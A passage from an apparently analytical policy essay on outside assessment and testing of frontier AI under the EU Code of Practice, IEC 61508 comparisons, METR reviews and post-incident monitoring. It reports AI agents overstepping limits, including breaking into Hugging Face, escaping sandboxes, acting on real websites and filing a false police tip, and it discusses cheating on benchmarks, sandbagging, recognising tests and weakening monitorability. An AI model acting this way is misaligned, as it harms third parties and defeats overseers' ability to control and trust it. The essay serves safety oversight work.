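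In both cases, the outsiders test a model. They do not have to judge whether the company chose sensible risk tiers, whether its safety margin is large enough, or whether it followed its own framework. The Code leaves those questions to the company, which must carry out a "Framework assessment" at least every 12 months. The company has to examine whether its framework is adequate for its present models and those it expects over the next year, and list any cases in which it did not follow the framework. This assessment addresses many of the same questions as a functional safety assessment, but the Code does not require independent assessors.

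### Oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance

Commitment 8 of the Code adds some independence within the company by dividing responsibility for systemic risk into four parts. A signatory may allocate them to suit its structure, but the AI Office presumes that it complies if it follows this pattern:

- *Oversight* belongs to a committee of the board, such as a risk or audit committee.
- *Ownership* belongs to executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research.
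- *Support and monitoring* belong to an executive, such as a chief risk officer, who is not also in charge of research or products.
- *Assurance* belongs to somebody like the head of internal audit, who tells the board whether the whole arrangement is adequate.

The head of internal audit would count as an independent department in the IEC's terms, which is one grade of independence below what the first table requires when a failure could kill very many people. The Code requires assurance from outside the company only "as appropriate".

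On October 28, 2026, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret this commitment. The report focuses on the division into four parts, which it finds most in need of clarification. It relates the Code's requirements to good practice in other safety-critical industries and ends with priorities and a detailed checklist for companies. The checklist should make it easier for the AI Office to spot a company that has given one person two incompatible roles, but it does not make internal assurance an external assessment.

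### External review in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's current policy provides for two outside checks. It requires an external review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses its threshold for automated AI research, and the public version omits too much for a reasonable outside researcher to judge the conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review. It had not done so for the August 2026 report, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

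The first condition depends on what Anthropic concludes about a particular model. The company's November announcement was based on models it expected to build, so the announcement does not settle whether the next report needs a review.

Anthropic's external reviewers must have experience testing for dangerous abilities and understand how such tests can mislead. Their organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they must have no close personal ties to its staff. The trust must approve the choice of reviewers. Reviewers receive a version of the report that omits only what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons. They judge whether it contains enough information, whether its reasoning is sound, and whether the public redactions are reasonable, and they identify any claims they dispute. They may publish anything except confidential information, including criticism of how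 Anthropic treated them.

The timing makes this review much weaker than an assessment under IEC 61508. The reviewers get the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, after the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it and any plans that depend on it. Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days, by which time it may already have acted on the plans. It hopes that reviewers will eventually finish before the board and the trust consider the report.

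In the other check, a third party examines about once a year whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. Anthropic excludes "substantive outcomes" from this check. IEC 61508 draws the same distinction between a functional safety audit, used to check whether people followed suitable procedures, and a functional safety assessment, used to judge whether the result is safe. A company could publish every report on time, obtain every signature and pass the annual check while badly underestimating a risk.

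### Testing a model, reviewing a report and judging a process

When companies announce that outsiders have "evaluated" them, they can mean quite different kinds of work. The security laboratory Irregular, for example, ran its challenges on the model Astra. Such a test produces evidence that nobody at the company selected, but it provides no evidence about dangers the testers did not think of or about what the company does with the result.

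A reviewer can find flaws in the argument of a company's report without access to the model, but cannot easily find evidence that the company left out. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample, its wording and the difficulty people have in estimating the effects it asked about.

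To judge an organisation's process, outsiders need to examine its decisions, records and staff as well as its models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a month-long pilot of this broader kind of review with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The pilot assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents working inside the companies, which release tests can miss. A functional safety assessment is broader still, because it covers every phase and ends with a recommendation about the whole system.

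### What METR did inside Anthropic

On November 5, 2026, METR published an estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and a review of what the company's August Risk Report had concluded about the danger of this acceleration. METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to Chan and Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

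METR had received much less information shortly before. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but it did not redact anything.

METR worked on the November assessment from August 12 to October 29, with effort equal to about two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computation, staff numbers and AI use. The data included scores for unreleased models. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR did not ask to use those models itself, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

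Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. A figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Part of the evidence was an index of many benchmarks, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. Other reasonable ways of analysing the index gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

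METR judged the July models to be low risk but possibly past the early warning threshold, and it could compare the public and private Risk Reports in reaching that verdict. Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly but had not doubled its pace. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private report was just below a twofold speed-up, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. Readers of the public report could not know how close to the threshold Anthropic thought it was.

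Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts, and details of what might slow the research down. METR could still share its main conclusions freely, and could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Halfway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. Under clause 8, a company cannot withdraw relevant information from its assessors in this way.

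METR had no power to stop anything. Its verdict on the July models appeared almost four months after the date it concerned, and Anthropic had used the models throughout. The verdict resembles a qualified acceptance, but Anthropic had no obligation to act on the qualification.

Publicity may still have had some effect. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, who read the findings as evidence that Anthropic had already crossed its main threshold for accelerated progress. Anthropic made its own announcement five days after METR published, though the timing at most suggests that publicity played a part.

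### Too few assessors

One objection to compulsory outside assessment is that hardly anyone is qualified to do it. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and also gives technical help to the European AI Office. If the regulator and the companies depend on the same few specialists, a mistake by those specialists could go unnoticed by both. Functional safety has many more experts, and one who wrote an article for Intertek has alone led more than 350 projects.

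Assessors are scarce, but the number needed may be modest. METR's November work took roughly 28 person-weeks. If ten companies each needed a review of that size for each of four risks, twice a year, the resulting 80 reviews would occupy about 50 people full time. A full assessment of every phase would take several times as many people, which is still few for an industry of this size. Training them is the harder part, because a good assessor has to understand both how frontier models work and how tests of them go wrong.

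Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluators who work inside AI companies, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). The announcement acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what these evaluators may see or how they should report it. Without standards, a large staff of evaluators could produce many assessments that nobody can compare.

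### Confidentiality

Companies also object that assessors would see trade secrets and information useful to attackers. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, Sam McCandlish, admitted that the redactions had made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other laboratories how to go faster. This argument has some force on safety grounds too, since one of the dangers METR was studying is that AI research moves too fast.

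But this is mainly a reason to limit publication. Functional safety assessors routinely handle confidential designs, and their reports usually go to the plant owner or the regulator rather than the public. METR (2026) describes sorting information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by codename.

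In October, Anthropic began giving six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff, along with company equipment and desks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents this as a way to let outsiders draw conclusions from evidence that Anthropic cannot publish. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company cannot veto their conclusions, but *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that it can still require some redactions. The public then has to trust METR's judgement. A regulator with the right to read the unredacted report could check that judgement without exposing the redacted material.

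### Assessors paid by the assessed

Accenture illustrates the third objection. According to Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. An evaluator in that position has reasons to avoid a damaging verdict. Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither exists yet.

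Plant owners also pay their assessors. IEC 61508 permits this because it defines an independent organisation by its management and resources, not by who pays it. The arrangement is less risky there because the assessor applies a published standard, so another assessor or a regulator can repeat the work and detect a lenient verdict. AI evaluators have no such standard, so who pays them matters more.

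Refusing payment does not remove every pressure. METR receives free use of AI models from the companies it evaluates, and it acknowledges that it could lose future access by criticising redactions. Bot Mutiny reports that one member of the November team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict checked the person's work. However, METR received far more access in August after publishing its unfavourable review in May. That is a single case, and it depended on Anthropic's willingness to invite its critics back. A legal right of access would protect evaluators better, as would placing government evaluators inside the companies, which some have proposed.

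## What testing before release can show

Even an independent assessor must rely on tests for much of the evidence about a new model. Testers check whether the model can do something dangerous and how reliably its safeguards prevent it. A single success, such as writing a working attack, is enough to prove a dangerous ability. Reassuring results are harder to interpret, and a "go" decision that relies on them may provide less assurance than it appears to, even about the risks that the tests cover.

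### Rare failures

Suppose testers send a model 10,000 dangerous requests and its safeguards stop them all. The safeguards might still fail occasionally. If each request has a probability p of getting through, the chance that n independent tests all come out clean is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance is only 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 10,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.0003. If users later make 100 million comparable requests, that rate would produce 30,000 failures. The true number could be far lower, perhaps zero, but testers cannot rule out 30,000 from these tests alone. To lower the bound to one expected failure in 100 million requests, they would need 300 million clean tests.

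Two papers from 1993 show what this means for software that must almost never fail. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered targets such as one failure in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating that rate by testing would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer. Littlewood and Strigini found in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only about an even chance of surviving the next 1,000, if engineers have no other evidence about it.

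AI developers can run thousands of copies of a model at once, so 300 million automated tests would be expensive but not absurd. But more computing power does not make the assumptions behind the bound true:

- *The tests resemble real use.* Clean results on questions about chemistry reveal little about requests for computer attacks.
- *The tests are independent.* If testers produce 10,000 prompts by rewording 100 ideas, they may have little more evidence than 100 tests would give, and the bound would then be close to 3%.
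- *The scoring catches every failure.* If an automatic grader misses half of them, the bound doubles.
- *The system stays the same.* A new tool or a changed filter can make the old results irrelevant.

Deliberate misuse violates the first assumption most, because attackers search for a request that works. If they publish it, the safeguards may fail almost every time someone copies it. The 3/n rule therefore suits accidents better, such as an agent deleting the wrong files, and the real uncertainty is larger for attacks.

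### Drawing out what a model can do

A dangerous model can look safe if testers fail to draw out its full abilities. Appendix 3.2 of the EU Code therefore requires testers to be as good at drawing out those abilities as the attackers in the company's risk scenarios, and to give the model tools like those it will have in products. Samwald and colleagues suggest adjusting the amount of computation per answer, training the model further on the task, and improving its prompts and its scaffolding, the software that lets a model work through many steps.

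Appendix 3.4 covers the people and resources needed for testing. Suitable testers might have a doctorate in the field, have designed a widely used test, or have three years of relevant work experience. They should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, to the model's internal computations. They also need engineers who can find software bugs and refusals that artificially lower the scores.

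Testers can use only the techniques that exist on the day of the test. After release, many more people will try prompts and tools for months, and some will find better ones. This is one reason the Code requires a safety margin.

Outside testers also have trouble knowing whether the developer has told them everything relevant. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release, it asked the company to complete an "assurance checklist". According to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. That confidence depends on the answers being accurate and complete.

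### Test settings and real use

Appendix 3.1 of the Code requires external validity, meaning that results should hold outside the test. Benchmarks often make models look more useful than they are at ordinary work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research organisation Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of employees, not even the two that lead its general index of AI capabilities. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that AI agents do substantially worse when evaluators judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it.

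When a test measures dangerous abilities, a score that is too high is usually a safer error than one that is too low, because it leads to more caution. A score can be too low when the test denies the model something a real attacker would have. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tried to avoid this by giving agents internet access in a cyber evaluation. In a small number of runs, the agents used that access to act against real targets outside their task.

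AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations in response. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that it then tightened internet access, added monitoring during the tests and reconsidered their design. By October 1 it could resume most of its evaluations. The changes make testing safer, but a model with restricted internet access simulates a real attacker less accurately. The Code calls for realistic tools, which can put outsiders at risk in cyber tests.

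### Tests that become too easy

A test is saturated when the strongest models solve nearly all of it. It can then show that a model is very capable but not how capable. METR's work on time horizons shows how quickly tests can become saturated. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. To estimate it, METR has people and models attempt the same tasks, fits a curve relating each model's chance of success to the time people took, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

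Estimating a model's time horizon requires enough tasks that the model fails. METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a plausible range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. By early 2026 the ranges had become much wider. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test suite had few very long tasks, and METR had often estimated how long these take humans instead of measuring it.

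If a company had set a risk tier at a horizon of 24 hours, the test could not have shown whether Opus 4.6 was far below it or well above it. The choice of statistical method also starts to matter more. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting one modelling mistake lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%. In April, Lee warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that METR's chart might soon be obsolete.

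METR responded by adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached 27 hours on the new, harder tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

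Models did worse on tasks that required judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such tasks are harder to saturate, but people have to mark them, so running many tests is expensive.

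At the pace METR has measured, even a large set of difficult tasks does not stay difficult for long. If the hardest tasks in a suite are eight times as long as the current time horizon, the horizon will reach them after three doublings, in less than 11 months.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to include the uncertainty in how long humans take to complete the tasks, which METR had treated as exactly known. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend is therefore more reliable than the figure for any one model, which is a problem for a release decision because it concerns one model.

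Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If a company spaced its risk tiers at equal multiples of the time horizon, the tiers would not be equal steps in ability.

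METR also explains that measuring a horizon at 99% reliability would take many more tasks. Under the 3/n rule, a model that solved all 228 of the tasks Fithian analysed could still have a failure rate of 1.3%, which is above the 1% that 99% reliability allows.

The Code's appendix on evaluations requires internal validity, meaning that a test must support the conclusion drawn from it. This should prevent a company from using a saturated test to argue that a model is below a tier, although the appendix has no specific rule about saturated tests. The company can instead build harder tests or assume that the model has reached the tier. OpenAI did both when it assessed Astra's cyber ability.

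### Models that recognise a test

Every calculation so far assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. A model that can detect a test could deliberately do badly on dangerous tasks, which researchers call sandbagging, or follow rules it would otherwise break. In that case, even a million tests that found no problem would be evidence only of how the model behaves when tested.

Needham and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models which were which. Given one of each, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Models have improved greatly since then, so the 83%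 figure probably understates what current ones can do.

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) gives evidence that a model can behave differently when it recognises a test. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly withholding information from its user, and the rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test. When the researchers altered this reasoning, covert actions became less common if the model believed it was in a test and more common if it did not. They therefore could not tell how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary use.

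Under the Code, a model's ability to recognise that it is being evaluated is a possible source of systemic risk, and Appendix 3.2 requires testers to minimise the risk that a model deceives them. One way to do this is to read the model's reasoning. METR used another AI model to review GPT-5's reasoning at scale and concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The review also found many cases of cheating.

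This check becomes weaker as models learn to solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's time horizon without written reasoning between 8 minutes and an hour. The range is wide because Astra nearly saturated that test suite too. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), written for AISI, reports that many of the properties that make it possible to oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than expected.

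Testers can make tests more realistic, for example by building them from records of real use. With access to a model's internal computations, which the Code provides for where appropriate, they might also find signs that the model has noticed a test when its written reasoning does not mention it. Neither method can yet prove that a model has not noticed the test.

### Limited time

The Code says testers need enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. Appendix 3.4 gives 20 business days as an example of adequate time, not a fixed minimum.

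Even 20 business days is a long time when developers are competing. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, as Cotra notes, and those 20 days would take up more than a third of that interval.

Running many copies in parallel gives testers more results, but some tests still take a long time. If testers had stopped Astra's 29-hour attack on a browser after a day, for example, they would have recorded a failure. Red-teaming also takes time because testers learn from each failed attempt, and they have to start again on the new version after a developer repairs a weakness.

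Better safeguards lengthen the search further. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the time AISI's experts took to find a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models. That is a roughly 40-fold increase. If the search now takes six hours, another increase of the same size would bring it to 240 hours, or 30 working days for one person. A lone tester who stopped after 20 days would probably miss the jailbreak.

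Outside testers may also be unavailable when a developer needs them. AISI's highest-risk cyber evaluations were still paused when OpenAI released Astra on September 3. A developer with a fixed launch date has little time to wait for testers to become available.

### What else can support a release

Defenders of release decisions can reply that a sensible company does not rely on test scores alone. It can also use safety margins, safeguards and staged access, each of which addresses a different part of the problem.

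A safety margin allows for errors whose approximate size the company knows. If time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3, a company could treat a tier as reached when the measured horizon is 2.3 times shorter than the tier's threshold. At the current rate of progress, this would bring the stricter safeguards forward by about four months. A margin is much less useful against sandbagging, because a model that hides an ability might score zero, which leaves the company with no basis for choosing the size of the margin.

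Safeguards reduce the need to know exactly what a model can do. A company that cannot rule out a dangerous ability can assume the model has it and protect against it. Appendix 3.3 of the Code requires the company to test its safeguards by attacking them, and to test more thoroughly the more it relies on them. The company must also consider whether anyone has already got around the safeguards and whether they are likely to become less effective. AISI's experts eventually found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested, so safeguards often help mainly by slowing attackers down and requiring more skill.

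Several layers protect better than one, but, as with the tank's relief valve and shutdown system, their benefits multiply only if they fail independently. An attacker who disguises a request as routine security work may get past both a filter and an account monitor. Butler and Finelli raised the same objection to running several versions of a program side by side, because engineers cannot show by testing that the versions will almost never fail together.

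Staged access improves the evidence. Suppose that, after its 10,000 clean tests, the developer first admits users who make one million comparable requests. At the upper bound of 0.0003, this stage risks 300 failures, compared with 30,000 for 100 million requests. If the developer watches closely and sees no failures, the bound falls to 0.000003. The next 100 million requests might then produce at most about 300 failures.

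These numbers come from real use, so the model has no artificial test to recognise. If the first users resemble the later ones, the numbers are also the best answer to the objection that tests do not resemble use. Vetted security firms are unlikely to attack a model as criminals would, so a first stage without failures is better evidence about accidents than about misuse. The developer must also be able to detect failures after release and restrict access when it finds them, which it cannot do once people have downloaded the parameters.

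## Risk during training and internal use

A release gate can reduce a risk only if the harm would come after release. If a model can do damage while its developer is still training or testing it, the release decision comes too late, and if the developer never plans to release the model, there is no release decision. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 under these conditions. The incident tests claim (c), that risks arising away from release lack comparable assurance.

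### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that each require an agent to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden string of data as proof. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the models had fewer safeguards in this test than the versions customers use.

Several models took part in the attack, but a research model that OpenAI calls Internal Model 1 carried out most of it. The model was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the company's technical report, as quoted by CyberScoop, OpenAI trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. Only a few employees used it, for research, and OpenAI did not intend to offer it to the public.

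The trouble started in training, two months before the attack:

- *May 12.* During a training run, an agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file, although OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation.
- *May 26.* An agent reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed such activity in late May.
- *June 27.* A monitoring tool raised an alert, but the evaluation continued, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.
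- *July 4 to 8.* Heavy activity by the agents brought down an internal service. The security team repaired it, which also erased the agents' messages, and evaluations resumed. The agents soon set up a new message board.
- *July 11 and 12.* Agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers and obtained passwords and some private data.
- *July 13 to 19.* Agents turned to OpenAI's own research systems and gained full control of one group of computers.
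- *July 19 to 21.* A security alert led OpenAI to investigate. It connected the activity to Hugging Face, which had disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and then admitted its part in public.

OpenAI brought in two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, for a total of six days on its premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

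They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the benchmark scored their answers. Many had a task that was unintentionally impossible, because nobody could exploit the flaw it involved. They had already worked out how to produce the hidden data by cheating, but their reasoning shows they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

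OpenAI's figures also suggest that the impossible tasks were a factor. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment and joined anyway, while others refused.

METR's account is stronger evidence than a company's description of its own accident, but it has limits. The investigators had over a thousand very long transcripts to review and gave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR said that unexplained redactions had not affected its important conclusions. METR did not examine the earlier events in training or OpenAI's plans to prevent a similar accident.

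A release gate could not have applied to Internal Model 1, because there was no release to approve. It also would not have helped much with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose agents copied some private data into a public dataset. Approval for customer use would have covered the model with its product safeguards, which were not in place during the evaluation.

### What OpenAI was not monitoring

Before the incident, OpenAI used AI monitors to read the written reasoning of many models it ran internally. It focused this monitoring on its main reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error from scored tasks, and on coding agents that its staff used. OpenAI considered these the riskiest activities because they combined strong models with access to tools and sensitive systems. Some other training runs and evaluations with tools, including the ExploitGym evaluations, had no such monitoring.

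OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. It also found that adding the instructions and control software from ChatGPT could make agents over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding infrastructure in a similar test. Both estimates are the company's own and concern an incident it had already studied, so the measures would probably be less effective against a new kind of failure.

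Staff had seen warning signs 46 days before the first commands ran on Hugging Face's servers, so the lack of monitoring was only part of the problem. The leaders of the July 5 security response did not know how important the earlier messages between agents were. They dealt with a broken service, and the evaluations restarted once it worked again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signals that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

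That restart would have been a good place for a gate. A reviewer with access to the May observations could have refused to let the agents continue until someone explained why they had been communicating. This would have been similar to IEC 61508's rule on hazards.

Training had also changed the model's behaviour. OpenAI reviewed a run that contributed to Internal Model 1 and found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings and communicated without permission, and that the scoring sometimes rewarded them for it. An assessment at the start of the run might therefore have found little wrong, and one at the end would have come after weeks of exposure.

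### Unintended actions at Anthropic and elsewhere

After OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic looked for similar cases and found that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On October 9, Anthropic reported in a wider review, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), that its Claude models had taken actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, a model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

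In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had released this small model the previous autumn, so it had already passed whatever checks the company required for release. Those checks could not control what the company later asked the model to do in its own tests. If the model had still been in development, the release decision would have come only after this unintended action.

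Government testers had the same problem. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions during its cyber tests, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. They included attempts to create fake online identities and to put malicious code into an open-source project. Meta had also reported that a model escaped its test environment. The danger therefore does not depend on one company's training methods. The frequency of such incidents is hard to estimate from the known cases, however, because companies find only what they look for.

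Models can also exceed their instructions in research tasks unrelated to hacking. IT Brief UK describes an OpenAI model that found a better way to train a small language model for a public speed competition. It was told to report the result only on the company's Slack, but it followed the competition's public rules instead and submitted its change to the project's website.

OpenAI withdrew the model from its staff, wrote new tests based on what had gone wrong, trained the model further and rebuilt some of the monitoring. It then restored access with restrictions. The decision to restore access was much like a gate, but the original decision to give staff access had not prevented the incidents.

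### The pause and the new monitoring

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff then reviewed each workload separately to decide whether it could resume. The company later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it intended to release, and put its largest planned run on hold while it did smaller experiments.

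Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development for safety reasons. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were a response both to Hugging Face and to its finding that Astra might be a Critical model. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese news report, mentions a September 29 announcement that OpenAI had paused training of its latest model, but does not make clear whether this was a second pause. By October 23, the company was writing about how to resume frontier training, in its *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

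The new monitoring starts with simple detectors that examine the model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or part of a word). They pass anything suspicious to slower, more capable AI investigators, which read the model's reasoning and follow its actions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

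Under these rules, an attack could continue for about an hour after the first sign of trouble. In July, the agents posted an average of more than 500 messages and files an hour, so a fast-moving group could do a lot in that time. But an hour is much better than the eight days that passed between the first commands on Hugging Face's servers and the alert that led OpenAI to investigate. OpenAI hopes eventually to shut down severe cases automatically.

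OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For Astra, it covers every use with tools. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute, which is the computation a model uses to produce its output. A test that needed 1,000 chip-hours would need about 200 more for monitoring, which is expensive when a company runs tens of thousands of agents. A developer under pressure might therefore leave some tests unmonitored.

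### Safety cases for training

The idea of asking for a safety argument before training is older than the incident. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop (including training and fine-tuning) as well as to deploy. OpenAI adopted a version of this idea on September 28, 2026, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which stated that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run".

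OpenAI treats a full safety case as a distant goal, because each new level of capability brings hard-to-predict behaviour. The guidelines cover three kinds of protection: training the model to behave as intended, which includes repairing tasks that reward cheating; containing the model with several layers of security; and monitoring that reliably catches the known kinds of misbehaviour.

卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for a Chinese financial news service, describes how the review should work:

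1. The training team writes the safety case.
2. Somebody outside the writing of it prepares a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head or vice-president of the research department, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.
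4. If the run goes ahead, it stops automatically when nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. Staff must also have a plan to pause all affected runs if they discover something that undermines the safety case, such as a new security flaw.

The leaders in charge of a run are accountable for its safety case and for any incident, and their performance reviews take this into account. The board's Safety and Security Committee can read the safety case, and auditors should have enough access to check it. The veto makes this process stricter on paper than OpenAI's release process, in which the Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations. A chief scientist who wants a run's results may be reluctant to veto it, but either of the other two people with a veto could still stop it.

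OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice when it published them. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated November 18, then described safeguards in three stages. During research, OpenAI contains models in isolated environments. For internal deployment, it tests their alignment and monitors them closely. For external deployment, it adds protection against misuse and large-scale misaligned behaviour.

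Only some of these measures are gates by the four-part definition, as the table shows.

| Measure | Can the answer be no? | Criteria set in advance? | Who can stop it? | Does the activity wait? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August pause | Yes | Partly; the Critical threshold existed, but OpenAI developed many conditions for restarting during the pause | OpenAI's leadership | Yes, until OpenAI clears each workload |
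| Monitoring with a 30-minute limit | Yes | Yes, for the kinds of behaviour that trigger an alert | Security, safety and research staff | No, it runs until an alert |
| Safety case for a training run | Yes | Partly; the guidelines list topics but give no pass mark | Each senior reviewer | Yes, if OpenAI applies the guidelines as written |
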